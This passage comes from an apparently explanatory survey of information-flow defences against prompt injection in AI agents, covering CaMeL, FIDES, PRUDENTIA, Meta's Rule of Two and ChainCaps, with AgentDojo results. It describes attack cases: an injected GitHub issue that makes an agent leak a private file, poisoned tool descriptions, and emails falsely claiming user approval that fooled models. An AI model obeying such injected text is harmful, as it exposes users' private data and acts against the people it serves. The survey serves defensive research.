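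The completion rates correspond to whole numbers of attack runs, so they probably show how much work the agents completed under attack. Security was almost the same with both models, but usefulness differed, especially on travel tasks.

According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the CaMeL paper reported two successful injections. In one, a document directed a payment, which CaMeL's designers consider outside the threats it covers. The other was arguably not an attack, because the agent had quoted hotel reviews containing the words that AgentDojo counts as a success. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems left much the same cases unsolved, and argues that these cases mark a limit of information-flow control in general.

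Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but suggest a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The call-blocking system Progent completed 59 of the same tasks but allowed at least 20 attacks.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, without attacks:

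| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |

Most of the loss came from the policies, so better models alone are unlikely to remove it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL maintains comparable task performance, which is hard to reconcile with these results. However, Slack is a demanding test. Costa and colleagues count 43 per cent of its tasks as requiring the agent to decide what to do from the data it reads, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks.

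### FIDES: tracking labels through the agent loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can still plan one step at a time. Software labels each tool result as it arrives. If the result would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example to forward an email.
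- It can have an isolated model without tools process the text. FIDES stores the answer in another variable.
- It can open the variable and read the text. The context then becomes untrusted, which restricts later calls.

The isolated model can also give a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If the assistant has it check whether the supplier's email requests the agenda, an attacker can change the answer but can't use it to give the assistant an instruction. An employer could reasonably let the assistant act on such an answer, which would unblock the reply. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers.

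They tested FIDES with GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Excluding results that AgentDojo misjudged or that did no harm, the attack succeeded 152 times against a plain agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Plain agent, no rules | Plain agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
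|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovered some of the usefulness that the rules removed, but it still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Many banking tasks failed because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

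Costa and colleagues also report that, with the rules switched off, FIDES reduced task completion by 6.3 per cent with OpenAI's o1 model. This figure measures the difficulty of working with variables, not the effect of enforcing the rules. With GPT-4o, the equivalent loss was 23.7 percentage points. When the rules were on, FIDES with o1 completed 16 per cent more tasks than a plain agent under the same rules.

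### Asking the user less often

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES because the tests let an agent without flow rules act freely, whereas in real use it would often have to ask the user before each important action. They therefore measured how many tasks agents could complete without asking for any approval. With o3-mini, a plain agent that had to ask before every important action completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks this way, and FIDES completed 50.1 per cent.

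PRUDENTIA, an improved version of FIDES, tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can take them into account when planning. It completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without approval. With o4-mini, it needed nearly half as many approvals as FIDES across the completed tasks (19.2, down from 36.8), while total task completion fell slightly, from 75.7 to 73.2 per cent.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can then do all ten. But this makes everything in the email trusted, including any instruction the user missed. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users reject actions caused by an attack, although Kao and colleagues' test with altered README files suggests that people can easily miss malicious instructions.

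Restrictive labels also spread as agents share data, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without language models. They counted how many tool calls introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Direct connections between agents reduced the spread because data passed through fewer intermediaries, and giving the sensitive tools to particular agents also helped. But even the best arrangement left some calls unnecessarily restricted. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

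### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A company can avoid labelling every file by removing one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

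If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, a person must supervise it or another reliable check must approve its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as making a payment, which can do harm without exporting data.

The office assistant could follow the rule in three ways:

| Property removed | What the assistant can still do | What it loses |
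|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Use colleagues' emails and company files, and send email | Reading the supplier's emails |
| Private data | Read the supplier's emails and reply | Using the company's private files and emails |
| External communication | Read everything and draft replies | Sending email without the user's approval |

Meta also suggests letting an agent send email without approval if the recipients are trusted. This rule would not stop the supplier's attack if the employer had listed the supplier as trusted.

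The main objection is that useful agents often need all three properties. An assistant that reads and answers email has them from the start. Meta accepts that some valuable uses will not fit the rule easily, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It suggests that an agent can change properties during a session. For example, it could research a topic online, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The restriction would also have to cover the agent's memory, because an instruction saved during the online research could take effect in a later session when the agent can communicate again.

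Flow labels are more flexible than Meta's Rule of Two because they let an agent have all three properties in one session and block only the calls that combine them dangerously. The Rule of Two is easier to apply, but Meta illustrates it with hypothetical agents and gives no test results. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a product feature that takes a similar approach.

### ChainCaps: permissions that only narrow

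An agent can leak data by combining tools even when it is allowed to use each one. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, adds public figures, writes a summary and emails it to a mailing list. The agent is allowed to use every tool involved, but the salary data should not leave the company. Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering.

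ChainCaps attaches a budget to each value, listing the actions and destinations that remain open to it. When a tool combines several values, the result keeps only the permissions they all share, and the tool's own settings can narrow these further:

```
B(result) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ … ∩ B(input k)
```

If an agent may only display salary data but may display or email public figures, it may display a summary of both but not email it. No later step can restore permission to email the summary unless someone authorises an exception. ChainCaps issues each exception as a signed token that works once, for one specific request.

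ChainCaps runs between the agent and its MCP servers, so developers don't have to change either. Jiang and colleagues tested it with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Attack success rates ranged from 25.2 to 67.8 per cent without ChainCaps and from 0 to 4.8 per cent with it, and the agents still completed at least 96 per cent of the harmless tasks. But on a harder set of harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly intervened in 45 per cent of cases, or 20 per cent if it reset the context's budget between tasks. Some of the remaining attacks used scripts or command-line operations that ChainCaps could not fully observe.

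The results depend heavily on the manifests, the files that describe what each tool does and what permissions its data has. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked all attacks when experts wrote the manifests, 90.9 per cent when the writers followed a checklist, and 27.3 per cent when the manifests were naive. The naive manifests also reduced completion of harmless tasks to 50 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps blocked many more recorded attacks than FIDES, but they tested a simplified model of FIDES instead of FIDES itself. The model gave each value a single label on one scale of secrecy. The real FIDES can also list who may read a value, so this comparison doesn't show which system is better.

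### FIDES in a Microsoft product

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an attack similar to the GitHub case. Instructions in a public issue lead an agent to read a private file and try to post its contents as a comment. FIDES blocks the comment because the agent's context now contains private data, and it can ask the user whether to override the block.

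By default, this version hides untrusted results from the main model and has an isolated model process them. Developers can switch this off and rely only on the checks before tool calls. They must also label their data sources. FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets a label, an attacker's text gets full trust and confidential data can go anywhere. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. It gives no figures on how many companies use the feature.

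### What the guarantees leave out

These systems guarantee only that the software applies its rules to the labels it has. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, although someone might have shared it more widely. For integrity, they labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo had an attack that used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear, but a company could not count on having such complete labels. Another way to assign labels is to trust any document that passes an injection detector, but that makes the guarantee depend on the detector.

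The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned tool descriptions. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning and say that CaMeL shares their assumptions about attackers. If the booking firm's description told the assistant to send the contract thread, FIDES would treat that instruction as trusted. The strict export rule would still block the transfer, because the booking firm is not a permitted reader. The looser rule would allow it, because it accepts any call made in a trusted context. If the description were labelled untrusted, the strict rule would block every export, because the host loads the description at the start.

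Data that the rules permit can still be false. An email could make an isolated model produce an empty summary. The supplier could also give the wrong meeting date, and the assistant might include it in a message to colleagues if the employer's rules allow untrusted text in the body. The strict rule stops emails that falsely claim the user has approved sending something, a deception that fooled Claude and other models. The model may accept the claim, but the software still treats the context as untrusted.

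An agent's actions can reveal information even if the data it sends does not. Suppose the assistant asks an isolated model whether the contract price is acceptable and books a meeting room only if the answer is yes. If the employer's rules allow this, anyone who sees the booking and knows the condition learns that the price is acceptable. FIDES restricts direct transfers of data but does not prevent this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues consider full protection too restrictive, because an agent that had read confidential data could then take almost no action that outsiders could observe.

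Finally, the rules do not limit an authorised recipient to the data it needs. A reader list covers what a person may see in general, whereas *N_d* contains only what that person needs for one task. FIDES also labels the user's own request as trusted and public by default. In Li and Xu's day-off example, the user mentioned their panic attacks in that request, so even the strict rule would let the assistant include them in the email to the manager. Preventing this requires a more restrictive label on the request, or software that removes unnecessary details from the email before the assistant sends it.
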